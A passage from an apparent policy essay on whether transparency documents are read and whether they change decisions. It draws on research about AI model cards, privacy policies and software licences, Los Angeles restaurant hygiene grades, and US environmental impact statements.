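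Winecoff and Bogen found the same problem inside organisations. Some developers misunderstand how bias could enter their work, so they write that bias isn't relevant. Others feel unqualified to guess how strangers will use a model, or worry that readers will assume a list of known problems is complete.

A longer template wouldn't necessarily help. Puhlfürß compiled 43 ethical requirements relevant to model documentation from guidelines, existing templates, earlier studies and actual model cards. A template covering all 43 would leave out fewer subjects, but a developer working alone would probably leave more of it blank or fill more of it with stock phrases.

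### How people use documents when choosing a model

Inside companies, documentation often leads to a conversation. Winecoff and Bogen report that many AI practitioners look at it briefly and then ask for a meeting, and that designers who study users often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. A brief look at a model card can therefore be useful if it helps the reader ask a better question. But someone who downloads a model from a stranger, or buys it through a vendor, may have nobody to ask.

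People also use documents for reference. Three of Boyd's engineers opened the datasheet, exclaimed at its length and closed it, but all three went back to it when they had a question about the data. An access log would show a few short visits, which could look like a lack of interest.

Readers look for different things depending on their job. According to Winecoff and Bogen, when one group of researchers developed a format for health data, machine learning experts wanted to know what was in the dataset, while medical experts wanted to know whether a doctor or a laboratory test had established each diagnosis. Both matter, because a model can learn to reproduce its labels perfectly even when the labels are wrong.

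Readers without technical training have more basic difficulties. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners who used documentation to assess a model's risks couldn't correctly identify what the model was for. Simpler wording didn't always help, and people still struggled with measures such as accuracy.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) explored letting readers try out a model and explore its documentation instead of only reading fixed text. The researchers first consulted experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, then observed analysts who used language models at work without formal training in the field, for a total of 30 participants. They concluded that careful design and interactivity matter for helping such analysts find their way around a model.

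In the loan example, this might help a bank analyst who doesn't know what a false rejection rate is. The analyst could enter two applicants who differ only in age and compare the results. But two invented applicants are a poor substitute for thousands of real ones, and a few good answers could make the analyst too confident. The study was designed to collect people's reactions, so it offers little evidence on whether they would choose better models.

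### What lawyers and campaigners want

Designers of AI documents often name policymakers and the public as intended readers but seldom ask them what they need. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people with experience of AI policy, 13 from civil-society organisations and six from law and regulation, for *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024). Each participant picked a type of document, such as Google's model cards or Microsoft's transparency notes, and read a real example while thinking aloud.

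The participants considered such documents valuable in general, but described four barriers to using them to protect the public:

1. **Companies put the people affected second.** Documents concentrate on a model's data and accuracy, while much of the harm comes from how people use it. A face-detection card might report equal accuracy for every group, which won't reassure people who fear surveillance. "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better," one researcher said.
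2. **Companies show off their better models.** They have little reason to publish documents about controversial or unfinished systems, where outside criticism could help most.
3. **Everyone relies too much on transparency.** One participant called it the least controversial demand that policymakers and campaigners can make. Another read a list of major limitations for a product that infers emotions from text and asked, in effect, why the company was still selling it.
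4. **Documents shift responsibility to users.** Participants thought one transparency note was more about the choices that customers should make than about the choices Microsoft had made.

The second barrier fits the evidence from New York, where some employers paid for bias audits and then kept them private. It fits the latest system cards less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI published several results that made their own models look worse. The fourth barrier resembles what happened in the study by Nunes and colleagues, where developers wrote only that a person should supervise the system.

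Participants also wanted information that few cards contain. They asked who had decided that the problem needed an AI system, what policy choices lay behind apparently technical decisions, and how much the company had paid the people who labelled the data. One participant who read Meta's document on the Instagram feed suspected that Meta had picked a harmless rule as its example, and wanted the full list of rules for choosing posts.

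These interviews are good evidence of what such readers want but weaker evidence of companies' motives, which the participants had to infer. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some people they contacted refused to take part in research that it funded. The harshest critics may therefore be missing, which would make the results too favourable to companies.

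### Why organisations write documents late

Developers rarely get much credit for documentation. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations usually reward people for work that goes directly into products, and that the person who writes a document often isn't the one who benefits from it. Writers who are short of time leave questions blank instead of finding someone who knows the answer, and they record what is useful to themselves. The people who knew the missing facts may have forgotten them by the time another team needs them.

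Better questions won't help much if the writer has no power to act on the answers. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of data labelling in which staff understood, without any help from a form, that racial identity is complicated. The organisation still had them sort people into fixed, separate categories because it put business demands first.

They also give a more encouraging example, in which documentation helped teams discuss what they meant by gender and agree on how to label it. The teams could act on the discussion because they were able to change the labels.

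Winecoff and Bogen draw on such cases to advise that organisations should write documents during development, decide who needs each one, and give readers information they have the authority to act on. A compliance officer, for example, can't rewrite the code. Some answers on a form could also trigger the next step automatically. If a developer selects "uses health data", the system could schedule a privacy review before the project continues. However, a fixed list of triggers could send harmless projects to review and miss dangers that nobody put on the list.

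The advice is sensible, but researchers have tested little of it. Winecoff and Bogen chose the publications they thought would be most informative and stopped when further ones added no new themes. This is a good way to collect reasons why documentation fails, but it doesn't show how common each reason is. Their review also draws on Boyd's experiment, so its cautious support for datasheets isn't independent confirmation of her result. Many people who propose a format test it by filling it in themselves, although they are far more motivated than the developers who will have to use it.

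### Cards that language models write and read

If developers lack time, they can have a language model write the card. This makes cards more complete, but its effect on accuracy is less clear, since nearly half of the generated cards in the test by Toma and colleagues contained at least one inaccuracy.

People aren't a very demanding standard of comparison, though. The 16 participants in the DocML test left 29 of the 48 planted errors in place, even though they had the notebook and instructions encouraging them to improve the card. A language model that compared every setting in the code with every number in the card might well have caught more. Bhat and colleagues avoided generating text automatically because they thought it would inevitably introduce errors and bias, but that was in 2023, and checking a card against code is easier than writing one.

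Documenting ethical concerns is harder to automate because they may not be recorded in any file. A language model working from the loan developer's code could report that the system used applicants' addresses, but not that the developer thought this a little unethical, since he only said so aloud. It might instead produce a reasonable paragraph about bias that would apply to any loan model.

A language model could be more useful as an interviewer. In Boyd's study, most engineers without a datasheet raised an ethical issue only after she began asking questions. A model could ask developers similar questions while they work and follow up on vague answers, without writing the answers for them. Developers who are willing to voice a doubt may still not want it in the published card, which is the problem Nunes and colleagues found.

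Language models can also read documents, as they did for the *AI Transparency Atlas*. A bank could have one pick out, from 20 vendors' cards, the ones that give error rates by age, so the cards' length would be much less of an obstacle. But if a vendor had copied last year's table into its card, the bank's model would report the wrong 6 per cent, as a hurried employee would, unless it could also run the vendor's scoring model on test data.

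Researchers could measure the trade-off by extending the DocML experiment. They could give some developers a generated draft with a few planted errors and others a blank template, then count the errors in the finished cards. They should also let the developers change the model itself and record how many do.

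## Privacy policies: what happens when almost nobody reads

Researchers have studied privacy policies and software licences on a much larger scale than AI model documentation, and some of their data come from people's ordinary shopping. Hardly any customers read either kind of document, but a document that most customers skip can still do some good if a few careful readers, or a regulator, hold the company to it.

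### How long reading would take

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long an average American internet user would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. The calculation has four steps:

1. The median policy on 75 of the most popular websites had 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, it takes about 10 minutes to read.
2. In March 2008, people visited an average of 66 different sites at work and 119 at home, with 14 appearing in both counts. Splitting those 14 evenly gives 59 sites at work and 112 at home.
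3. People return to many of the same sites, so twelve monthly counts can't simply be added up. Over four weeks, the number of different sites was 66 per cent of the sum of the weekly counts at work and 74 per cent at home. Applying the same percentages to twelve months gives 59 × 12 × 0.66 = 467 sites at work and 112 × 12 × 0.74 = 995 at home, or 1,462 in all.
4. Reading 1,462 policies for 10 minutes each takes about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

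The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, but its table and arithmetic support 244. The third step of the calculation is the weakest, because people probably revisit the same sites more over a year than over a month. McDonald and Cranor think their count of sites may be too low, but the evidence they cite comes from only 25 people. Half of 244 hours would still be about three working weeks.

Skimming privacy policies also takes a long time. Participants in an online study took about six minutes to find a company's street address near the end of its policy. At that rate, skimming every policy a person encounters would take 154 hours a year.

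At the time, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), favoured letting the industry regulate itself. That approach relied on customers comparing privacy policies and choosing companies that treated their data well. McDonald and Cranor think comparing sites might double the time needed to read policies, and some sites, such as Wikipedia, have no direct substitute. They valued the time Americans would need just to read the policies, without comparing them, at $781 billion a year. All online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

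Nobody expected people to spend that much time. Cranor studies privacy policies for a living, and in Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, she says she doesn't spend 244 hours a year on them either. Documents can also be far longer than the ones she measured. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, examined the privacy policies and terms of service of 70 digital services and found that those of 57 services would take an hour or more to read. The policies and terms of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS totalled 123,049 words, about twice the length of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

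### How many people open a licence

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for paid software opened the licence, and most who opened it read only a small part.

In a working paper with the same title, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) describe the method and an earlier sample of 66 companies. The visitors belonged to a panel of households that had agreed to let a research company record every page they opened. The researchers left out companies that made buyers agree to the licence at checkout, so they measured only how many people chose to open it. They counted a visitor as a reader after just over one second on the licence page.

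Even by that generous standard, visitors opened a licence in only 55 of 120,545 visits to companies selling software, or 0.05 per cent. The share was highest among people who had started to check out, at six in 3,534, or 0.17 per cent. Half of those who opened a licence spent 29 seconds or less on it, though the average licence would take eight to ten minutes to read.

The few readers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. Bakos and colleagues also checked whether shoppers learned about licences from 25 popular review and technology sites. In 148,552 visits to those sites, three shoppers looked at anything about licence terms.

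### Agreeing to give up a kidney

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people notice what they are agreeing to. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), they invited 543 undergraduates to join an invented social network called NameDrop, whose terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022), they repeated the test with 500 people aged 50 or over, using terms that required a kidney instead.

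| | Undergraduates | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time needed to read the terms | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

When asked afterwards about any concerns, only four of the 500 older adults mentioned the kidney clause. Some others may have noticed it and taken it for a joke. But 83 people rejected the terms, so most of them must have had a reason other than the kidney clause. Those who rejected the terms hadn't spent significantly longer reading than those who accepted.

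The 2022 paper, which uses data from June 2017, also shows why surveys are a poor way to measure reading. Participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's policy spent an average of 70 seconds on it. *Have you read your privacy policies*, a blog post by New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, cites a statistic that 94 per cent of Australians don't read all the policies that apply to them. That would include anyone who reads nine policies out of ten, as well as anyone who has never opened one.

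How a policy is presented makes some difference to whether people read it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80 per cent of people ticked a box without following the link to a policy. People who saw the 451-word policy on the page itself spent close to a minute on it, enough to read perhaps half. But Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, points out that disclosure must both get more people to read and affect the decisions of those who do. The time people spent on the policy is evidence of reading, but not of any effect on their decisions.

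### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think the problem goes well beyond long documents. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), Ben-Shahar and Schneider examine laws that require a company or professional to give people standard information before a decision, from mortgage terms to the risks of surgery. They don't deny that information can help people. They argue that these laws work only if a long series of things all go right:

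1. Law-makers choose a problem that information can solve and specify the right information.
2. The organisation understands the rule, collects accurate data and presents it usefully.
3. The reader finds the information and realises that it matters.
4. The reader understands it.
5. The reader has time for it, on top of every other disclosure.
6. The reader wants to make the decision personally and makes a better one as a result.

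If each of the six had an independent 80 per cent chance of going right, the chance of all six going right would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would consider 80 per cent far too optimistic for most of them.

Lawmakers have little reason to check whether the first condition holds. Disclosure costs the government almost nothing, offends few people and lets politicians show that they have acted. The US Senate voted 92 to 0 for the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. When a disclosure fails, people usually conclude that it should have contained more, so the forms get longer.

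The second condition can fail even when everyone is honest. The Clery Act requires US colleges to publish crime figures. They must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and one expert who audits the figures said she had never found a fully compliant campus. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes will also look more dangerous than one that doesn't. AI developers face the same problem, because a company that tests its model more thoroughly will have more failures to put in its system card.

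The information often doesn't reach readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey in which fewer than 1 per cent of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, although people commonly say that quality of care matters most to them. Simpler wording has limits too, because explaining a complicated choice in short words makes the text longer.

Their most original point concerns the fifth condition, which they call the accumulation problem. They imagine a man named Chris Consumer who spends a day reading every disclosure he meets, including the label on his jam, a towing company's charges, a 3,350-word set of website terms and the risks of a flu shot, and who falls asleep reading his mortgage papers. Lawmakers consider whether each new disclosure would help with a particular decision, but nobody is responsible for how much people are asked to read in total.

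Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". There is strong evidence that disclosure often fails, but past failures don't prove that it "cannot be fixed". The argument is also mainly about ordinary people making unfamiliar choices when dealing with a more experienced party, so it applies less well to readers who make the same kind of decision every week.

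### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

Schwartz and Wilde argued in 1979 that a market can produce good terms even if only a minority of customers read them. If enough customers read the terms and refuse bad ones, a seller who can't tell readers from non-readers will offer good terms to everybody. Courts have relied on similar reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a software licence partly because it expected competition between sellers to protect consumers.

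The argument depends on how many readers are enough, as a simplified version of Bakos and colleagues' model shows. Suppose 1,000 people want a program that sells for $100. Including a year of technical support would cost the seller $20 per customer, and the seller has no other costs. People who read the licence won't buy the program without support, while everyone else buys it either way.

With support, the seller earns 1,000 × ($100 − $20) = $80,000. Without it, the seller loses the readers but keeps the full $100 from everyone else. If there are 200 readers, that is also $80,000. So at least a fifth of the shoppers must read the licence before including support pays. In general, good terms pay when

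share of readers ≥ extra cost of good terms ÷ profit per sale with bad terms

In reality, about two of the 1,000 would open the licence. The seller would lose $200 in sales by leaving out support but save nearly $20,000.

The $20 comes from Bakos and colleagues' estimate that support costs about 20 per cent of a program's price, based on what software companies charge for it. Schwartz and Wilde's own example needed 20 to 30 per cent of customers to be informed. With 0.17 per cent of buyers reading, the seller would offer only improvements that cost less than 17 cents on a $100 program. The support estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than 100 times too high for the argument to hold.

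Low readership doesn't prove that licences are unfair. Bakos and colleagues cite a study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 licences. Nearly all of them favoured the seller more than the law's default rules did, but many weren't as harsh as the law would allow. Something other than readers must be holding sellers back, perhaps their reputation, the threat of lawsuits, or repeat customers who learn the terms by experience.

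### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Supporters of disclosure can point to restaurant hygiene grades, which are much simpler than privacy policies. Since 1998, restaurants in much of Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. Fung, Graham and Weil made these grades their main example of "targeted transparency" in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. The term means giving people simple information relevant to a particular choice when they make it. A diner can read the grade in a second before deciding whether to go in.

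The evidence came from Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspectors had been visiting these restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results in the window. The county introduced the grades within two months of a television report that used hidden cameras to show dirty kitchens. Jin and Leslie combined inspection scores, restaurants' sales tax records and hospital admissions from 1996 to 1998, and reported three main effects:

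- Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent because of the grades. The average score rose much more, from around 75 to 90, so other changes must also have contributed.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B. Before the grades, revenue hadn't responded to hygiene scores at all.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

The third result attracted the most attention. Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about adopting grades and found that officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61 per cent of them.

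Ho and colleagues also found the figure unreliable. They extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling by the time grading started. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the whole of California, including northern areas that the outbreak had affected less. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to southern counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading, it produced an apparent benefit there too.

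In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion. They found a pronounced fall in illness compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of southern California. That might be because restaurants in neighbouring counties became cleaner too, for example because some belonged to the same chains. But the southern counties are the better comparison because they shared the outbreak, so it's safest to treat the effect on illness as unproven.

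Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two results. The revenue result is still good evidence that diners read the grades and acted on them. The result on scores is now harder to interpret, because inspectors might have become more generous once a low mark could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue against that explanation. The Transparency Policy Project, which publishes a case study drawn from *Full Disclosure*, notes later research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

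In a 2014 review of research on disclosure, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman concluded that disclosure often changes the behaviour of those who must disclose more than it changes the behaviour of readers. A restaurant owner who expects to have to display a C hygiene grade has a reason to clean the kitchen before the inspector arrives. If every owner does this, diners see only good grades and have nothing to react to, even though the policy has worked. Having to publish test results might affect AI developers in the same way.

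The Los Angeles restaurant study once looked like strong evidence of such an effect, and the review treated it as a model of successful disclosure. Without the illness result, it's much less certain that kitchens became cleaner. The owners' incentive also depended on customers reading the grades, since an A brought in 5 per cent more revenue than a B. When only two in 1,000 shoppers read a software licence, the company has no comparable reason to improve it.

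### Regulators who hold companies to their policies

A privacy policy that no customer opens can still be useful to a regulator. McDonald and Cranor explain that the FTC didn't generally require websites to have a policy, but treated a published one as binding. If a company broke its promises, the FTC could act against it for deceiving customers, without waiting for them to read the policy and complain.

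The FTC even used one company's promises against another. CartManager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops that had promised not to sell their customers' data. CartManager secretly rented out the shops' customer lists. It had no privacy policy of its own to break, so the FTC argued that violating its clients' policies was unfair.

California's lawsuit over OpenAI's public assurances relies on a similar idea. For this purpose, an AI document needs only one reader, as long as that reader has legal powers and can find out what really happened.

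Deception law does little about a company that openly claims the right to share anything with anyone. NameDrop disclosed its demand for a kidney, so a regulator couldn't have accused it of hiding it. Courts can refuse to enforce a shockingly one-sided term even if it was accurately disclosed.

Counting privacy policies can give a misleading impression of progress. In 1998, the FTC reported that 92 per cent of US commercial websites collected data but only 14 per cent gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. The number of sites with policies then rose year after year, but privacy concerns still made many people reluctant to shop online. McDonald and Cranor cite a study in which sites that had paid for a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe typically offered weaker protection than sites without one.

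### How AI documents compare

| | Privacy policy | Restaurant grade | Model card for a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The company | A county inspector | The vendor |
| Length | Thousands of words | One letter | One or two pages in the original design |
| Who should read it | Every customer | Every diner | Staff who buy or check software |
| What the reader does next | Clicks to agree | Goes in or walks on | Compares vendors, asks questions, signs or refuses |

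The privacy research applies most directly to people who get AI with one click. A developer who downloads a model from Hugging Face, or an employee who signs up for a chatbot, is in much the same position as the software shoppers. They are unlikely to read a card, and almost none of them would attempt a system card that takes four hours to read.

The accumulation problem affects professionals too. A bank with 20 AI vendors that each update their model several times a year could receive a new document almost every week. Software could do some of the reading. Privacy researchers tried this with P3P, a standard that put policies into a form web browsers could check against a user's preferences, but most users never became familiar with it. Language models have a better chance of success because they don't need companies to adopt a special format.

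The comparison with privacy policies doesn't hold for large purchases. A bank choosing a loan model may spend months on the decision, pay people to examine the options and ask for test results that aren't in the model card. Ten minutes of reading is trivial next to the cost of a bad contract. So professional buyers plausibly read far more than consumers do, but nobody seems to have measured this.

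People affected by an AI system are worse off than either group. A software shopper who dislikes the licence can buy something else, but a loan applicant doesn't choose the bank's model and may not know it exists. Even an applicant who read the whole model card could pressure the vendor only by complaining or going to another bank, which might use the same model.

The informed-minority argument is more likely to work for AI than for licences, because a vendor's incentive depends on how much of its revenue comes from customers who read. Suppose a vendor has 100 banks as customers, and only the five largest read its model card. If those five provide 40 per cent of its revenue, twice the 20 per cent needed in the software example, the vendor has good reason to fix the high error rate for young applicants.

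But Schwartz and Wilde assumed that sellers can't tell readers from non-readers, whereas a vendor knows which banks asked about the error rate. If the vendor sells the same model to everyone, retraining it helps all 100 banks and their applicants. If the vendor adjusts the model separately for each customer, it can fix the problem for the five large banks and not for the other 95.

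## Environmental impact statements: fifty years of evidence on decisions

A US federal agency is supposed to write an environmental impact statement before it decides whether to build, fund or permit a project such as a dam or a motorway, whereas a company writes its privacy policy about decisions it has already made. The National Environmental Policy Act introduced the requirement in 1970, and many US states and other countries copied it. The designers of algorithmic impact assessments also borrowed from it. No other compulsory document has such a long record of evidence on whether writing it changes what an organisation does.

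### How the procedure works

About one per cent of environmental reviews are full statements, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), the White House office responsible for the Act. Other projects get a shorter assessment or fall into a category that the reviewing agency treats as harmless.

Suppose a state wants federal money for a bypass that would cross a marsh, and the damage could be serious. The traditional procedure has seven steps:

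1. The federal highway agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public and other agencies which effects it should study. This step is known as scoping.
2. The agency chooses alternatives to compare, such as a route around the marsh, a wider version of the existing road, and building nothing.
3. It publishes a draft statement that forecasts the effects of each alternative.
4. Anyone can comment on the draft.
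5. The agency answers the comments and publishes a final statement.
6. It announces its choice, with reasons, in a record of decision.
7. Opponents can sue. If the judge finds the statement inadequate, the agency may have to do more work on it, and the project may have to stop in the meantime.

These steps don't require the agency to choose the route around the marsh. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The Court held that the Forest Service had to discuss ways of reducing the damage but didn't have to adopt any of them. The Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the project to wipe out the local mule deer herd.

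The Act therefore makes a project wait until its document is good enough, but then lets it go ahead however harmful the document shows it to be.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made the requirements for environmental review easier to meet. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had ruled that the federal railway board should have considered the effects of more oil drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* (Buffa, O’Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the justices reversed that ruling 8–0.

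Judges must now defer more to agencies about what a statement should cover. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that an approval can sometimes stand while the agency fixes a flawed statement. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the decision, arguing that some lower courts had turned a documentation requirement into a way to block projects. But the board can now leave out drilling and refining, which could easily do more environmental harm than the railway track. An AI developer that followed the same logic would describe its model but not how customers were likely to use it.

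The government has also repealed the rules that applied to every agency. Many of the steps above came from these rules, which the Council issued, and the Act itself describes them in much less detail. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered it to rescind them, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The repeal became final in January 2026. Agencies now mainly follow their own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Each agency therefore has more freedom to shorten or drop a step such as public comment on the draft, within the limits Congress has set.

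### Length, delay and fear of lawsuits

For statements completed in 2024, the median time from notice of intent to final statement was 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). This was 28 per cent less than in 2020, which implies a median of about three years then. The figures cover 1,903 completed statements, so they exclude projects whose statements were abandoned before completion.

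The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours free markets, reports that the median length of environmental impact statements peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019. The 2019 figure is about the length of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Appendices don't count towards the limit, so an agency can comply by moving material into them.

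Lawsuits give agencies a reason to write more. An opponent can win by showing that an agency left something out of a statement, but not by showing that the statement is too long. An agency that loses over traffic noise, for example, will probably cover noise at length in its next statement, whether or not it matters there. In the *Seven County* opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Kavanaugh blamed strict lower courts for causing agencies that feared litigation to write ever longer statements.

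Some evidence suggests that spending more time on a statement protects an agency from lawsuits. The R Street Institute found that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to be sued. But the Forest Service also makes logging decisions, which attract well-organised opponents however carefully it writes its statements.

If Mowshowitz is right about why system cards include so much predictable material, AI developers may have the same habit, even though they face nothing like the lawsuits brought under the Act.

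### Whether the forecasts came true

An impact statement can only inform a decision if its forecasts are reasonably accurate. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher checked the accuracy of such forecasts in a study published as a book in 1987. Culhane also described the work in a chapter of Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

The researchers drew a random sample of 150 statements from 1974 to 1978 and picked 29 for fieldwork. These 29 covered dams, roads, nuclear plants, forests and housing, and contained 1,105 forecasts. Nearly two-thirds of the forecasts used only words, less than a quarter included any numbers, and only one included a numerical probability.

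The team then compared 239 of the forecasts with what had happened, using agency records, site data and 120 interviews. Culhane's 17 categories fall into four groups:

| Result | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to what happened | 69 | 29% |
| Not wrong, but mostly vague, obvious or a forecast of no effect | 85 | 36% |
| Partly wrong, or wrong in an unclear way | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harm that the agency missed or greatly understated | 20 | 8% |

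Culhane summed up the forecasts as "not inaccurate", a double negative he chose because the largest group was vague enough to fit very different outcomes. For a block of flats in St Paul, Minnesota, for example, the housing department wrote that local schools had enough room for the new pupils, which would have been true whether enrolment fell or almost doubled.

The clear failures included a forecast that there was "no possibility" of bullets from a firing range reaching a new housing estate in Virginia. In April 1983, a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there. In Massachusetts, the main economic argument for deepening a harbour channel was that larger tankers could use it. After the Army Corps of Engineers deepened the channel, the number of deep-draught ships fell, because the power station that received most of them closed at about the same time.

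Agencies' promises to limit damage were more reliable than their forecasts. Among the effects it checked, the team recorded 15 cases in which an agency had carried out such a promise and one in which it hadn't. Before blasting rock near oil tanks in the same harbour, the Corps promised to keep vibration at the nearest building on shore to 0.5 inches per second. A contractor measured every blast, and the highest reading was 0.53, about the same as a small child jumping on a carpeted floor. Anyone could check that promise because it set a numerical limit and somebody had the job of measuring the vibration.

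The forecasts were least accurate on the controversial effects, where decision-makers most needed them. The researchers often struggled to find adequate data, especially on wildlife, water and land. The agencies hadn't been tracking their projects' effects, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

A later British study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, found a higher success rate. It examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and judged 79 per cent of the checkable ones accurate or nearly accurate. Only 56 per cent could be checked, so those judged so made up 44 per cent of the total.

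Rare disasters, which frontier AI developers worry about most, are harder to forecast. Another chapter in the Environment Canada volume, by Hunsaker and Lee, covers the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Regulators had estimated that a large loss of coolant would give the surrounding population a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. Estimates for the accident in March 1979 ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900. The forecast was about the right size, but regulators had assumed a large break in the cooling system. Their estimate gave readers no warning of what actually happened, which was that a relief valve stuck open and operators switched off pumps that were supplying cooling water.

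### Specialists inside and critics outside

Culhane describes three theories of how the Act improves decisions: by bringing scientific analysis to them, by bringing people who care about the environment into agencies, or by exposing agencies to outside scrutiny. Weak forecasts are a serious problem for the first theory but not for the other two.

The best-known work on the people involved is *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), political scientist Serge Taylor's study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) explains how this change can happen, using the example of a dam-building agency staffed by civil engineers. Once the agency has to study fish, it needs to hire fisheries scientists, who probably value fish more than the engineers do. The scientists then take part in discussions about where to put the next dam.

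Agencies can hire biologists and still ignore them. Taylor found that an environmental unit's influence depended on its own commitment, its autonomy, the clarity of its goals and support from outside. Critics of a project can provide that outside support. A biologist who says that a dam will kill salmon may not persuade an engineer, but the engineer has to pay attention if the biologist can add that a fishing group will probably sue and win.

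Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, interviewed 16 people who worked on environmental assessments and 16 who worked on cost-benefit analyses. He found that more independent analysts are better able to challenge the decision their agency prefers, but that independence also has a drawback. The drawback is probably that they learn about projects later. For example, an analyst in a separate office may hear about a dam only after the engineers have settled on a site.

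This research gives good reasons to think that the Act changed how agencies work. But it relies on case studies and interviews, so we can't use it to estimate what share of dams or logging plans would have been different without the Act.

### Changes before and after publication

A project is easiest to change before anyone publishes an impact statement about it. In the bypass example, moving the road during scoping means redrawing a line on a map. Moving it after the draft means new surveys and perhaps another round of comments, and moving it after the record of decision may take a court order.

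The law professor Bradley Karkkainen has pointed to an even earlier effect. A full statement is slow and expensive to produce, so agencies try to design projects that don't need one. The highway agency might move the bypass away from the marsh, or promise to restore enough wetland elsewhere that the remaining damage no longer counts as significant. The requirement would then have reduced the damage even though the agency wrote only a shorter assessment.

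The fall in the number of statements fits this account. Culhane reports that federal agencies wrote 10,475 in the Act's first decade, or about 1,000 a year. The Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines Report* (2025) counts 1,903 final statements from 2010 to 2024, about 127 a year. Some of the fall must have other causes, such as fewer large dams and motorways and a better understanding of which projects need a statement. Avoiding statements can also do harm. Legal Planet gives the example of an agency that doesn't thin a forest because of the paperwork, leaving more fuel for a wildfire.

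Publication lets people outside the agency read the statement, and they sometimes predict a project's effects more accurately than the agency does. In one of Culhane's cases, the Environmental Protection Agency commented that a Corps project would have a harmful effect. The Corps, which was free to reject the comment, flatly denied this in the final statement, and the effect then occurred.

Lawsuits are the easiest effect to see because courts publish their decisions. A judge can delay a project until the agency writes a better statement, and if the delay is long enough, the sponsor may change or drop the plan. But a project dropped this way isn't necessarily one of the most harmful. It may just have had richer opponents or weaker finances than other projects.

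### Whether statements justify choices already made

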